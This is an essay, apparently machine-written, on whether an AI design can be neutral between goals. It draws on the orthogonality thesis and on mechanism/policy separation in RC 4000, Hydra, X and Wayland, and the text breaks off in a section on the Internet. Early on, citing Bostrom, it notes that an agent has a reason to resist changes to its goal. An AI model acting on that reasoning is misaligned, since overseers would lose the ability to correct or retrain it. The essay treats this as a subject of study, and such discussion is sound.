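# Can an AI architecture be neutral between goals?

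## What it would mean for a design to be neutral between goals

A goal-agnostic AI architecture is a design for an intelligent agent that favours no particular goal. In the simplest version, a laboratory builds an agent that can model the world, predict the results of its actions and make plans, without deciding what the agent should aim at. Some years later, when philosophers, voters or the laboratory's directors have settled on a value system (the part of an agent that determines which outcomes or actions it prefers), engineers load it into the agent, which pursues it as competently as it would any other.

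Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, called this hope the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards. He noticed that people who hold it sometimes also assume the philosophical questions can wait. If the thesis is false, then by the time anyone takes up those questions, the builders will already have narrowed the range of values the agent can take.

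### Mechanism and policy

Programmers have had a version of the same hope since the 1960s. They distinguish mechanism, the part of a system that makes actions possible without determining which ones are taken, from policy, the rules for how the mechanism is used. (This report uses "an agent's policy" for the reinforcement learning sense of the word, a rule from situations to actions.) In a hotel's card lock system, the readers, bolts and server connection are mechanism, and they can open any door or keep it shut. The database of which card opens which door at which hours is policy. A manager who wants to keep the cleaners out of the wine cellar after ten o'clock only has to edit the database, whereas with metal keys the manager would have to change the lock.

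The separation came into operating systems with the RC 4000, a Danish computer. Per Brinch Hansen and his colleagues began writing its system software in 1967 and had it running in 1969. In *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*, Brinch Hansen (1970) complained that most operating systems were designed around one mode of operation, such as batch processing or real-time control, so thoroughly that users found it hopeless to change. His team instead wrote a small nucleus that, in his words, "has no built-in strategy". It creates, starts, stops and removes processes (programs in execution) and carries messages between them. Operating systems run on top of the nucleus as ordinary programs, so a computing site can replace one while the machine runs, or run several at once.

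Brinch Hansen (2000) wrote in *The Evolution of Operating Systems* that this idea was probably the RC 4000's most important contribution. He traced its current name, the separation of mechanism and policy, to a 1974 paper by William Wulf. The IEEE Computer Society's award profile, *Per Brinch Hansen*, also credits the RC 4000 with introducing the separation.

But the nucleus still contained one strategy, a scheduling policy that shared computing time among active processes in round-robin fashion, whatever their place in the hierarchy. A parent process could work around this policy by stopping one of its children and starting another, which by the published timings took about 30 milliseconds, long enough for some 7,500 ordinary instructions. A programmer who wanted any other division of time therefore had to write the code for it and accept that delay at every switch. Brinch Hansen allowed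 that a final verdict would have to wait until people had built several operating systems on the nucleus. One that they did build, Boss 2, handled batch jobs, time-sharing and process control side by side, though it needed an extended version of the nucleus.

### Four tests of neutrality

So "neutral" can mean more than one thing, and it helps to have separate tests.

One part of neutrality is expressiveness, which means that people can state every goal in the form the design accepts. If the hotel's database has columns only for card, door and hours, it can't hold the rule that nobody may enter the cash room alone, because that rule depends on who else is inside.

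A neutral design would also serve different goals equally well for equal effort, apart from how hard the goals themselves are. Curing a disease is harder than counting to a million, but that doesn't make an architecture biased. The RC 4000's scheduling is a better example of bias, because the extra effort came from the nucleus rather than the difficulty of the jobs.

A design also has a default, which is what it does when a goal is unspecified or only partly specified. When the card server loses power, for example, the doors either stay locked or unlock. Someone has to choose which, and that choice puts either security or escape from fire first.

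Replaceability is whether people can set a system's goal after building it, and change it again later. The card lock passes this test, since the manager can rewrite every row in an afternoon, but it fails on expressiveness, since no set of rows can express the rule about the cash room. Replaceability is harder to achieve with capable agents. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) points out that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone changes it. Replaceability therefore depends partly on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its designers correct it, change its goals or shut it down.

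### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not establish

A well-known claim in AI safety, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, can look like an answer to the question of neutrality. The thesis is that an agent, however clever or dull, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, not wisdom or moral insight. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

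Bostrom admits that a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong narrowed the claim to allow for these exceptions. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

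The thesis has a weak form and a strong form, which Yudkowsky explains with paperclips in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip it made. People could work out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat, so the problem of making paperclips is tractable. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself. The only difficulty is working out which actions would achieve the goal, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as one that wanted the aliens' money.

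(The labels are not fixed. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), "strong" means that an intelligence level and a goal are compatible in any environment, and "weak" that they are compatible in at least some.)

Yudkowsky's strong form sounds a good deal like the cost test, down to the allowance for how hard the goal is. It is still a claim about a different thing. The orthogonality thesis supplies an agent for each goal, possibly a different kind of agent each time. The laboratory that wants to choose values later needs one design that will take them all. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers:

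Orthogonality: for every goal G, there is an agent A such that A pursues G intelligently (∀G ∃A).

Neutral architecture: there is a design D such that, for every goal G, an agent of design D can pursue G intelligently (∃D ∀G).

A neutral architecture would make the orthogonality thesis true, but the thesis could also be true without one. There could be a suitable design for each goal even if no single design suits every goal.

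Yudkowsky himself makes this point, writing that orthogonality "does not require that all agent designs be equally compatible with all goals". His example is AIXI-tl, a computable variant of an idealised reward-maximising agent called AIXI. Its goal has to be a direct function of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so nobody could easily rework it to care whether enormous diamonds exist in the world. An agent that cares about diamonds may well be possible, but it would need a different architecture.

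The second claim can't be derived from the first by imagining a machine that stores every agent and runs whichever one the customer asks for. There are endless possible goals, so the machine could not store an agent for each. It would need a procedure that turns a description of a goal into a suitable agent. Such a procedure would already be a neutral architecture, and the orthogonality thesis does not guarantee that one exists. Armstrong's argument for the thesis uses something similar, an imaginary super-agent with vast resources that designs a practical agent for its own goal, but he assumes from the start that the super-agent can have any goal.

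Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build its intelligence.

Replaceability is a still stronger requirement, since the same running agent would have to accept one goal after another. Beren Millidge, in *orthogonality is expensive*, separates "orthogonality in design" (for any goal, engineers can construct an agent that optimises it) from "orthogonality at runtime" (an agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates). A switchable agent would have a model of the world, a planner and a reward function, which is a rule that scores what happens at each step, and engineers could swap any of the three without changing the others. Millidge argues that such agents use a lot of computation because they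 plan afresh at every step. Engineers often avoid this by training an agent to go more or less straight from a situation to an action. What it has learned under one reward function may then be useless under another. In the extreme case, it never learns facts that made no difference to its old goal, and changing the goal can't recover them.

This argument about trade-offs includes no measurements, and Millidge leaves open how steeply the required resources rise, which is what a laboratory would most need to know. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that a neutral design, if one exists, will have to compete with non-neutral designs that need fewer resources.

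Some critics attack the orthogonality thesis itself, though often without disputing that agents with strange goals could exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay of April 2026, accepts that they could. It argues against the further idea that a crude goal would survive training, self-modification and competition, on the grounds that "intelligence is not a neutral engine". An agent devoted to paperclips has to preserve the concept of a paperclip every time it revises its physics, while a rival that simply seeks more intelligence does not. If that is right, real-world architectures will fail the cost test, even though no engineer chose the bias. But "human welfare" is no closer to fundamental physics than "paperclip" is, so the same penalty would presumably apply to the values people want to give an AI. The argument also rests mostly on analogies with evolution.

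*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also starts from evolution, and argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems a fair description of organisms. How far it applies to machines depends on how much their training resembles natural selection, and the argument does little to refute the claim that an agent with an odd goal is at least possible.

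A more worrying possibility is that only some tractable goals can stay stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves. Yudkowsky reports, hoping he is quoting correctly, that the researcher Paul Christiano gives this idea significant probability. Goals friendly to humans might not be among the stable ones.

### Whether artefacts can carry values

Philosophers of technology have argued about neutrality for much longer, mostly about simpler objects. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the neutral view with a knife that one person uses to murder and another uses to peel an apple for someone who is starving. On this view, the knife is a mere instrument in both cases. The view's best-known defender, Joseph Pitt, defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what that person does. He argues that technological products, such as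 bridges, are "dead matter" and endorse nothing, so any values involved belong to the people who design and use them.

Most philosophers of technology disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. They argue that designing has a purpose, and that its products suit some goals and serve others badly or not at all. An essay from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, gives the example of a gun, which makes one way of killing much more likely even though it doesn't decide to kill anyone. Langdon Winner went further and argued that some technologies need, or strongly favour, particular political arrangements. Nuclear power, for instance, seems to require an authoritative management structure. Winner's most famous example, the supposedly racist bridges of the New York planner Robert Moses, is weaker because later scholars have questioned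 whether the story is true.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Pitt could agree that a knife peels apples better than it ladles soup and still hold that all the values are in the cook. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, observe that hardly anyone besides Pitt takes the talk of values "in" an object literally. Most people who call a design neutral mean that the design alone gives no reason to expect results in line with any particular value. The four tests are ways to check that claim for a given design.

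Swoboda and Lauwaert also think that AI undermines Pitt's own argument. Unlike a bridge or a razor, an artificial agent makes decisions. It ranks options and picks one, and Pitt says that ranking options is what values are for. They add evidence from text-based games, in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. This is good evidence against the claim that technology must always be neutral, but weaker evidence against a goal-agnostic architecture. If much the same agent can run with or without the moral model, then the mechanism can be separated from the policy, as the laboratory hopes. A defender of Pitt could say that the agent is dead matter, like the knife, until a person loads a goal, and that the values are that person's.

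The best reason to doubt this picture is Gabriel's argument that the way engineers build an agent may limit which values it can be given. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent to increase its total reward over time. Act utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness, has the same structure, so he expects it to be comparatively easy to fit. A morality that asks only for enough of something, such as sufficient respect without excessive deference, would probably fit less well. Rights would probably be harder still, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total, though Gabriel writes that it "remains to be seen" how hard they would be in practice. Kantian theories would probably also be harder, because they require an agent that understands what a reason is. Gabriel would keep the simple thesis as an aim, which he calls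 "value-open design", but he thinks AI researchers may have to pursue it deliberately.

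## The Hydra operating system: separating policy from mechanism

Brinch Hansen traced the phrase "separation of mechanism and policy" to a 1974 paper about Hydra, a kernel that William Wulf and his colleagues wrote at Carnegie Mellon University. A kernel is the privileged core of an operating system and controls the hardware directly. Hydra ran on C.mmp, a machine that joined up to 16 minicomputers to one large shared memory. The group built both between 1971 and 1977, after a study of the computing needs of artificial intelligence research recommended a machine with many processors.

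Few people had used such a machine, so the designers did not know which facilities it should offer. Wulf, Levin and Pierson (1975) wrote in *Overview of the Hydra Operating System Development* that the system's philosophy was essentially to admit that they could not foresee every use people would make of it. They wanted ordinary users to be able to write file systems, schedulers and similar facilities as unprivileged programs, and they wanted rival versions of each to run side by side. They complained that built-in policies that supposedly behave well on average often fail in the special cases a particular user cares about. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) wanted to leave such decisions to the person building a system on top of the kernel.

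Hydra's designers applied this separation to protection as well as to processors and memory. In their view, "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". The kernel's mechanism was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a file, together with a list of what its holder may do to that object. Users could define new kinds of object, with new operations to permit or forbid. The designers deliberately left ownership out of the kernel because including it would have ruled out some kinds of secure system.

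This openness had limits. A user could build a different protection scheme, but only on top of capabilities. Leaving out ownership also made it harder to write an ordinary policy for charging users for storage. Objects had no owners, so it was unclear whom to charge, and the designers never solved that problem.

### Why the separation was a compromise

Handing scheduling to user programs was riskier. Wulf, Levin and Harbison, three of the designers, explain in *HYDRA/C.mmp* (1981) why they could not do it completely. Any user program may contain bugs, and its author may be hostile, so a program that sets policy can't have direct access to hardware or data through which it could wreck other people's work. It also must not monopolise the machine, on purpose or by accident. Consulting the program is slow too, because the kernel has to switch into the program's protected environment and back,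 and doing that at every scheduling decision would have taken far too long.

So the designers settled for less than full user control, a compromise they called "policy/mechanism separation". They divided scheduling by time scale. A part of the kernel called KMPS (Kernel Multiprogramming System) made the decisions that come up every few milliseconds. User-level programs called Policy Modules made those on time scales of a large fraction of a second or more. Several Policy Modules could run at once, each managing its own processes.

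A Policy Module began by creating a process and attaching a mailbox to it, through which KMPS would report back. It then chose the process's settings:

| Setting | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Priority | Which processes ran first; a higher-priority process displaced a lower one |
| Time-slice length | How long the process could run before KMPS gave others of equal priority a turn |
| Number of slices | How many turns it got before going back to the Policy Module |
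| Processor mask | Which of the processors it could use |
| Working-set limit | How much main memory it could take without the module's consent |
| Wait time | How long it could sit blocked, waiting for some event, before going back to the module |

Next, the module handed the process to KMPS, which checked that it would fit in main memory and that at least one permitted processor existed. If the module had given each of its processes the same priority and thirty one-second slices, KMPS would run them in rotation on any free processors. When a process had used its thirty seconds, KMPS would stop it and put a message in the mailbox giving the reason, the resources it had used and the current load on the machine. The module could then restart the process with the same or different settings, or leave it stopped and run something else.

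In between, KMPS scheduled processes without the Policy Modules. In one of the book's examples, three processors are running processes A, B and C, with priorities 50, 14 and 6. Process D, with priority 20, is waiting for a signal from A, and its mask allows it to run only on B's processor. When A sends the signal, D displaces B. B can run on any processor, so it displaces C, which has to wait. The Policy Modules chose the numbers that led to this result.

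Policy Modules were programs too, so something had to schedule them. In principle one module could control another, but the designers never found a real need for that. They usually gave a module's own processes unlimited settings, so these processes never left KMPS and the kernel's built-in policy scheduled them.

A faulty module could not bring down the kernel or slow the processes of other modules, but it could leave its own processes stopped. Only Policy Modules could create processes, and once KMPS had returned a process to its module, the process stayed stopped until the module restarted it. On the test of defaults, this is about as close to neutral as a scheduler can get, because nothing runs without a policy. The drawback is that a user's job could be left waiting for a module that had crashed. The second module the group built, PM1, ran as several processes partly so that it could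 survive the failure of one of them.

### Policy with adjustable settings

Wulf and colleagues call KMPS a "parametrized policy". The policy was to run the highest-priority processes first and take turns among those of equal priority, and the parameters were the settings in the table. KMPS was therefore different from a mechanism such as a bolt or a card reader, which can serve any rule. Brinch Hansen's RC 4000 nucleus had also shared time by taking turns, but Hydra let users adjust how the turns worked.

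Users could therefore have many policies, but only those that some combination of settings would produce. For example, a module could give one process about three times as much processor time as another by making its time slices three times as long. But a user might want four processes that constantly exchange data to run either all at the same moment or not at all. No combination of settings could express that rule, because each setting applied to only one process. High priorities might produce the same result on a lightly loaded machine, but could not guarantee it once other modules had urgent work.

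The designers ran into this limit. C.mmp used two processor models, and the older PDP-11/20 was much slower than the PDP-11/40. A process with no special needs ought to move to a faster processor when one becomes free. The original KMPS could not do this, so the designers had to add the ability to the kernel later. They added other features as Policy Modules became more sophisticated, and grew unhappy with how complicated the connection between KMPS and the modules had become. A module could even receive notice that a process had woken up before receiving notice that it was blocked.

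Memory was more awkward still, because Hydra tied its management to scheduling. Main memory could not hold every program's data at once, so the system moved fixed-size blocks, called pages, between memory and disk. Every process under KMPS's control had to have its current pages in main memory, and when KMPS returned a process to its module, those pages became eligible for removal. A module therefore had no direct way to keep a process's pages in memory while denying it processor time, which a user might well want for a job that has to restart quickly. Wulf and colleagues conceded that modules should have had separate control of memory and processor time, but they thought the interface was already too complicated to add more features.

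### Fairness as a policy

The designers' claims about how much policy remained in the kernel became more modest over time. In 1975, Wulf and colleagues required the kernel mechanisms to have "no policy". In the corresponding passage of the 1981 book, the requirement is "minimal policy". Levin and colleagues (1975), who presented Hydra's mechanisms for scheduling, paging and protection, made a more exact claim. They wrote that the policy decisions left in the kernel existed only to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, "and then only to the extent of guaranteeing fairness".

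Fairness may have seemed too obvious to count as a policy. Kaffes notes in *Research for Practice* that operating-system scheduling focused on it for a long time. But someone has to decide what counts as fair. Suppose one Policy Module runs two processes for one user, and another runs ten processes for each of two users. If each module gets an equal share, the first user gets twice as much time as either of the others. If each process gets an equal share, that user gets only a fifth as much. Neither division suits a laboratory that wants one urgent computation to use the whole machine while everyone else waits. The 1981 book mentions an equitable share for each module, but only as something that KMPS "could attempt" to provide.

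A guarantee can also waste resources. According to a student review of the Levin paper, posted at the University of Wisconsin in 2015, Hydra guaranteed each module a certain amount of main memory, which could be inefficient when a module did not use all of it.

By 1981 some of the policy in the kernel had little to do with fairness. Moving processes to faster processors, for example, was about speed. A kernel process called the Paging Demon decided which pages to remove from memory. When free space ran low, it looked for pages that no active process was using. The designers had first tried to predict how soon a program would need each page again, but dropped that method because it performed badly. These engineering choices were sensible, but they were about efficiency and the designers made them on behalf of every user, so the 1975 claim does not fit the kernel the book describes.

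### What the separation cost

The book's chapter on measurements gives a good idea of how much processor time the separation added. Navindra Jain, a doctoral student, timed semaphores, which programs use to make one process wait until another signals it to continue. Putting a process to sleep and waking it again took 3.1 milliseconds of processor time with the kernel's own semaphores. With the semaphores Hydra offered users, it took 17.6 milliseconds if the signal came within the wait time that the Policy Module had set. If the signal came later, KMPS had to return the process to its module, and the time rose to 87.9 milliseconds plus 1.8 for each page the process was using, not counting the time spent moving the pages.

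PM1 itself took about 66 of those milliseconds, or roughly 24,000 instructions on these processors, to decide what to do with one process. In ordinary sessions with several users, sleeping and waking through the user-level semaphores took 8.5% of processor time, compared with 0.6% for the kernel's semaphores.

Hydra's flexibility slowed some kinds of work much more than others. Peter Oleinick tested a program that finds where a function crosses zero by splitting the search among several processors, which have to wait for one another after every round. Scheduling by the Policy Module made it as much as 2.8 times slower. The problem went away when KMPS waited about 300 milliseconds before involving the module, because most waits ended by then and so KMPS consulted it less often. Oleinick also tested HARPY, a speech recognition program that mostly computed and made little use of the kernel,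 and found no significant slowdown from Hydra. Because the slowdown was so uneven, the design does poorly on the test of overhead.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the separation itself. Wulf and colleagues blame part of it on their own implementation. Whenever a process blocked on a user-level semaphore, the kernel did most of the work of returning it to its module, even if the signal arrived in time and the module was never notified. They also blame the hardware, and saw no reason why a better processor should need more than a dozen or so instructions to switch between protected environments. Jain measured the overhead of one early attempt on an unsuitable machine, so the figures can't show that every such separation would have as much overhead.

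The designers wrote that the separation "still seems a good one to us", but that its overhead in Hydra was too high. They disagreed about how to fix this. Some thought the kernel should have had more discretion over paging, with Policy Modules only giving advice. Others thought the modules should have had more control, including control of paging separately from scheduling. They believed the modules were slow because they constantly had to infer what the kernel was doing.

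The measurements do not settle the matter. PM1 took a long time over each decision, which is what one would expect if it had to work around the kernel, but is also a reason to consult such programs less. The group would have had to build a second version to find out, and they never got the chance. They still believed that an efficient separation was possible, though they admitted they had no firm idea how to achieve it.

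### The revival in Linux

*Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) revives the idea for data centres. It opens with the Hydra designers' complaint about policies that work only on average, and goes further than they did by proposing to move all policy decisions from the kernels of individual servers to the cluster manager, the software that assigns work to machines across a data centre.

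Google's ghOSt, which Humphries and colleagues presented in 2021, is closer to Hydra. The Linux kernel reports events, such as a task waking up or blocking, to an ordinary program called an agent, which chooses the task to run next. Engineers can write the agent in any programming language and replace it without restarting the machine. In tests that included Google Search, ghOSt's throughput and response times were comparable to those of the standard Linux scheduler. PageFlex, a 2025 system, applies the same approach to memory by letting user programs set Linux's paging policies.

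Linux itself has included a related feature, sched_ext, since late 2024. An administrator loads the policy into the kernel as a program in a restricted form called BPF, and the kernel checks that it is safe before running it. This avoids most of the slow switching that had pushed Hydra's designers towards adjustable settings. The policy can be a program instead of a row of numbers, so the user with four processes that must run together could write that rule directly. Policies are much more expressive as a result, and much easier to replace, because the administrator can swap them while the machine is running.

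The kernel still has to deal with policies that go wrong. If a ghOSt agent leaves a task that is ready to run waiting beyond a set limit, the kernel removes the agent and returns its tasks to the standard scheduler. With sched_ext, the kernel does the same if the policy program makes an error or leaves a task waiting beyond a limit, which can be set to at most 30 seconds. The time limit is a crude check, because a wasteful or grossly unfair policy can keep running as long as no task waits too long. A policy that deliberately held a ready task until the evening, when electricity is cheaper, would be removed even if it was working as its author intended.

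Hydra had no standard scheduler to fall back on, so a process could wait forever for a broken Policy Module. Linux does have one, so processes keep running, but under a policy that the kernel's developers chose.

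## The X Window System: leaving policy to others

About ten years after the Hydra group tried to let users write their own schedulers, two programmers tried something similar with the screen. The X Window System, or X, was for decades the standard software for putting windows on Unix and Linux computers. It began at MIT in June 1984, when two groups needed a window system at the same time. One wanted to debug programs that ran across several machines. The other, Project Athena, expected to have thousands of workstations and did not yet know what displays some of them would have.

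Scheifler and Gettys (1986) argued in *The X Window System* that no single user interface was best. Communities disagreed about what a good one looked like, and experts and novices wanted different things even within one community. So X had to provide "hooks (mechanism) rather than religion (policy)".

### How X divided the work

The X server is a program that controls the display, keyboard and mouse. Every other program, from a clock to a text editor, is a client. A client connects to the server, perhaps from another machine on the network, and sends it requests to create windows and draw text, lines and images in them. The server sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. It has no built-in menus, so a programmer who wants a menu can make a small window for each item and highlight the item when the server signals that the mouse has entered its window.

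Two other kinds of software supply the policy. A window manager, which is itself a client, sets the position and size of windows and usually adds borders and title bars. A toolkit is a library of ready-made buttons, menus and scroll bars that programmers build into their applications. Users can swap the window manager while their applications keep running, but they can't easily swap the toolkit inside an application.

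This division slowed X only slightly. On one Digital workstation, Scheifler and Gettys measured 19,500 characters or 3,500 short lines per second, both locally and over a local network, which was close to the limit of the display hardware. The X server can draw a letter without involving the window manager, whereas Hydra's kernel had to return to a Policy Module repeatedly to keep a process running.

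The early versions were less neutral than the slogan. In Version 10, which the 1986 paper describes, applications chose the initial size and position of their own windows, so nobody could write a satisfactory window manager that tiled the screen automatically. The server also raised a window to the top whenever a client displayed, moved or resized it. Scheifler and Gettys admitted that this rule seemed to simplify the server but also "happened to match the basic management interface we expected to build". They planned to drop the rule in the next version and to let window managers intercept a client's request to display or move a window before the server carried it out.

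### What the flexibility made possible

By the late 1990s, people had written window managers that overlapped windows, tiled them, or imitated Microsoft Windows and NeXTSTEP. In *The Two Edged Sword*, Gettys (1998) was proud of this range, and of the fact that ten-year-old applications still ran without changes. One widely used program, xterm, was slightly older than X itself. Gettys called this flexibility one of X's greatest strengths and its greatest weakness.

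The weakness of this approach was that it did not give users the consistent look they badly want across applications. The window manager gave every window a matching title bar, but the buttons and menus inside came from whichever toolkit the programmer had picked, perhaps many years before. Gettys wanted programmers to treat a toolkit as broken if users could not adjust it to look like the others. He did not want everyone to adopt a single style, because that style would age too.

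Others thought the designers had made a mistake. Larry McVoy, an engineer at Sun, wrote in 1991 that separating policy from mechanism was the worst thing anyone could do to a user interface, worse than making it bad but consistent. He thought the designers should have taken a little longer and matched what the early Macintosh offered. Dave Thomas was milder in *Mechanism and Policy* (2003). He considered X and its policy-rich rivals merely different, but he doubted that X deserved credit for adapting to new ideas, because it had stayed much the same while hundreds of people worked to supply what it lacked.

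Judged by the effort it required, X has a mixed record. It made no style of interface much easier to build than another, but anyone who wanted a complete and consistent desktop had to build most of it and then persuade other programmers to use the same parts.

### Agreeing on policy afterwards

Some policies work only if everyone follows them. The *Inter-Client Communication Conventions Manual* (ICCCM; Rosenthal, 1994) explains that because X Version 11 specified mechanism and not policy, a client might work correctly alone and still fail to coexist with others on the same screen. The manual supplies the conventions that clients need to share.

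Copying and pasting between applications works only if both follow the same procedure. When a user selects some text, the first application registers with the server as the owner of the selection. When the user pastes, the second application requests the text in a particular format and specifies one of its own windows to receive it. The first application converts the text, attaches it to that window and sends a notice that it is ready. The server only passes the messages and data along. If two programmers had invented different procedures, each application could have copied and pasted within its own windows but not into the other's.

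Rosenthal tried to keep the conventions neutral between styles of window management. Programmers often told him that their application was important and had to stay on top of the others. He replied that someone debugging that application would want the debugger on top, so the choice belonged to the user or the system administrator. But if a client doesn't specify its preferences, the window manager uses whatever values are "convenient", which in practice means values that the window manager's author chose.

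In a status report on the ICCCM, Rosenthal (1989) recalled that nobody had understood how much the conventions mattered until shortly after the first release of Version 11. He then spent about three months emailing questions to people writing window managers, and put together a 25-page draft in time for the second release. The draft included warnings that many parts would have to change, but companies and authors were rushing to get software and books to market. With nothing else to work from, they gave it too much weight.

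Rosenthal later thought that including the draft had been a mistake. The reviewers who turned it into a standard had to make many compromises so that programs written for the draft would keep working. But they removed an unreliable rule about colours that had unintentionally dictated part of how interfaces looked and behaved.

### Trust between programs

X also contained a policy about access. The server checked a client's right to connect, but once connected, the client could do anything with any window whose identifying number it had or guessed, including other applications' windows.

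Scheifler and Gettys chose this design because a window manager has to move and resize windows that it did not create, and they wanted anyone to be able to write one. They also thought that checking every operation would slow the system down without making it much safer, because a client was extremely unlikely to interfere with another's windows by accident. That argument does not apply to a client that interferes on purpose. Some professors at MIT argued "vociferously" for disabling even the check at connection.

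The separation of policy from mechanism made eavesdropping easier in another way. In Version 10, only one client at a time could control the input to a given window. The designers planned to let several clients receive events from the same window, so that the window manager and the program directing keyboard input could be separate. A malicious client could then also read what a user typed into another application, while that application went on receiving it.

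Wiggins (1996), in *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns*, examined each protocol request to see what a hostile client could do once connected. Such a client could read keystrokes, copy what other windows displayed, or imitate another application's window so that the user typed into the wrong one. As a remedy, he described dividing clients into trusted and untrusted groups and keeping untrusted clients away from the windows of trusted ones.

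This was difficult because useful software had come to rely on the openness. Window managers would always have to be trusted. Pasting was also a problem, because the application that owns the text has to attach it to another application's window, which is the kind of access Wiggins wanted to forbid. A popular drag-and-drop system needed similar exceptions.

The X Consortium released an extension that divided clients into trusted and untrusted groups, but it did not protect untrusted clients from one another. If a user runs a web browser and another sandboxed program as untrusted, each can still spy on the other, according to OSnews. In *Application of the Flask Architecture to the X Window System Server* (2007), Walsh, who worked at the US National Security Agency, judged two levels too coarse for general use. Walsh added points in the server where a security module could check each request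 and refuse it.

Martin Peres was less hopeful about repairing X. He argued in *Wayland Compositors* (2014) that most of the protections could not be added without breaking too many legitimate applications, and that permitting only those applications would not help much because there were so many. In *Securing X*, Packard listed some simple fixes, such as delivering input only to the client that owns the window and disabling by default the facilities for generating artificial input. He noted that the second fix breaks accessibility software.

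The problem became more visible when Linux distributors began to isolate applications from one another. In 2016 Ubuntu introduced Snap packages, which restrict the files and services an application can use. Security Affairs reported the developer Matthew Garrett's objection that under X a Snap application could still read the keystrokes meant for any other application. He wrote a demonstration program that stole passwords this way. Ubuntu's own developers conceded that X was not secure. They also showed that a calculator could not open once a user withdrew its permission to use the display. An administrator could not let an application draw on the screen without also letting it spy on other applications.

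### Moving the decision into the compositor

Wayland, the intended replacement for X, has a different default. It relies on a compositor, the program that combines all the windows into the picture on the screen. Modern X desktops also have a compositor, but it is separate from the server. Wayland's developers point out that the X server may therefore not have a window's actual position on the screen, for instance when the compositor has shrunk or rotated the window. Under Wayland, the compositor is also the server, so it receives the input, determines which window it is meant for, and sends it only to that window.

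According to *The status of Wayland security* (Edge, 2014), an application under Wayland cannot read another's input, forge input that seems to come from the user, or seize all the input for itself. *XReallyEvilTeddy* (2016) objected, in reply to Garrett, that this improves security only if other routes between applications are also closed. For example, a hostile program that can tamper with how another program starts can spy on it without using the window system.

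Some people also need software that breaks these rules. Screen readers and screenshot tools have to see other windows, and on-screen keyboards have to generate input. Peres wanted compositors to grant these powers when the user clearly asked for them, for example by pressing the Print Screen key, and to let users grant them to particular applications in advance. He saw pop-up questions as a last resort, because studies had found that people almost always click "allow" unless the questions are very rare. He and the other developers in the discussion could not agree on one policy, so they proposed, once again, to separate the policy from the code and let each compositor load its own.

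Wayland changed the default from allowing access to refusing it and left the exceptions to the people who write compositors, so the window system is still not neutral about trust. Because the compositor usually manages the windows too, someone who wants a new style of window management may have to write or modify a whole compositor, which is a bigger job than writing a window manager for X.

### Decisions that nobody meant to make

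If designers don't make a decision that a system needs, somebody else makes it, or it comes about by accident. Scheifler and Gettys at first left open which pixels a sloping line or a curve should cover, so that each display could use its fastest method. The hardware makers' choices then determined what users saw. Scheifler and Gettys later considered this a poor decision, because the applications that drew complex shapes were the ones that needed predictable results. Toolkit programmers also decided what a button looked like, and some of the early conventions between applications resulted from a release deadline.

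In slides for a USENIX conference in 2000, Gettys wrote, "We never believed there should be no policy!" He and his colleagues had doubted that they could build a good user interface, but thought they could build a system on which other people might build one. That is a sensible reason to leave the decision to others, provided that the later choice is easy to reverse. A user who disliked one window manager could start another. The trust between applications was much harder to reverse, because window managers, pasting and accessibility tools depended on it by the time most people objected.

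X's defenders say that critics like McVoy blame it for failing at something it never attempted. In *X11 bashing*, Sidana (1991) replied to McVoy that the designers had set out to separate policy from mechanism, not to provide a user interface, and had succeeded. Computer manufacturers then adopted X as a commercial standard because they urgently needed an answer to a rival system, NeWS. Commercial users wanted consistency, so programmers added toolkits as an afterthought. One could similarly defend the trust between applications, since, as Edge notes, computing was much less dangerous when X began.

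I think this is fair to the designers as far as the interface goes.

The wider use was partly expected, though. By 1986 Scheifler and Gettys were already redesigning X, with advice from universities and companies, as a standard for building window systems over the next several years. Sidana also conceded that X would never be as good as a system designed from scratch for its new purpose, and called this the penalty of retrofitting.

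## The Internet: design rules that favour some users

The designers of X left decisions about the screen to the people who wrote other software. The Internet's designers took a similar approach, keeping the network simple and putting most functions in the computers attached to it.

### A simple network with the work done at its edge

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark first presented at a conference in 1981, explains the reasoning. One of its examples is a program that copies a file from a disk on one computer to a disk on another. The cable, a disk or a router (a machine that passes data on towards its destination) could corrupt the file. Engineers could make every link in the network check the data it carries, but those checks would miss an error made by a disk. So the two computers have to compare the file that arrived with the file that left, and send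 it again if they differ. Once they do that, the file can get across correctly without checks inside the network, which are worth adding only if they save time, for instance by catching errors early on a bad link.

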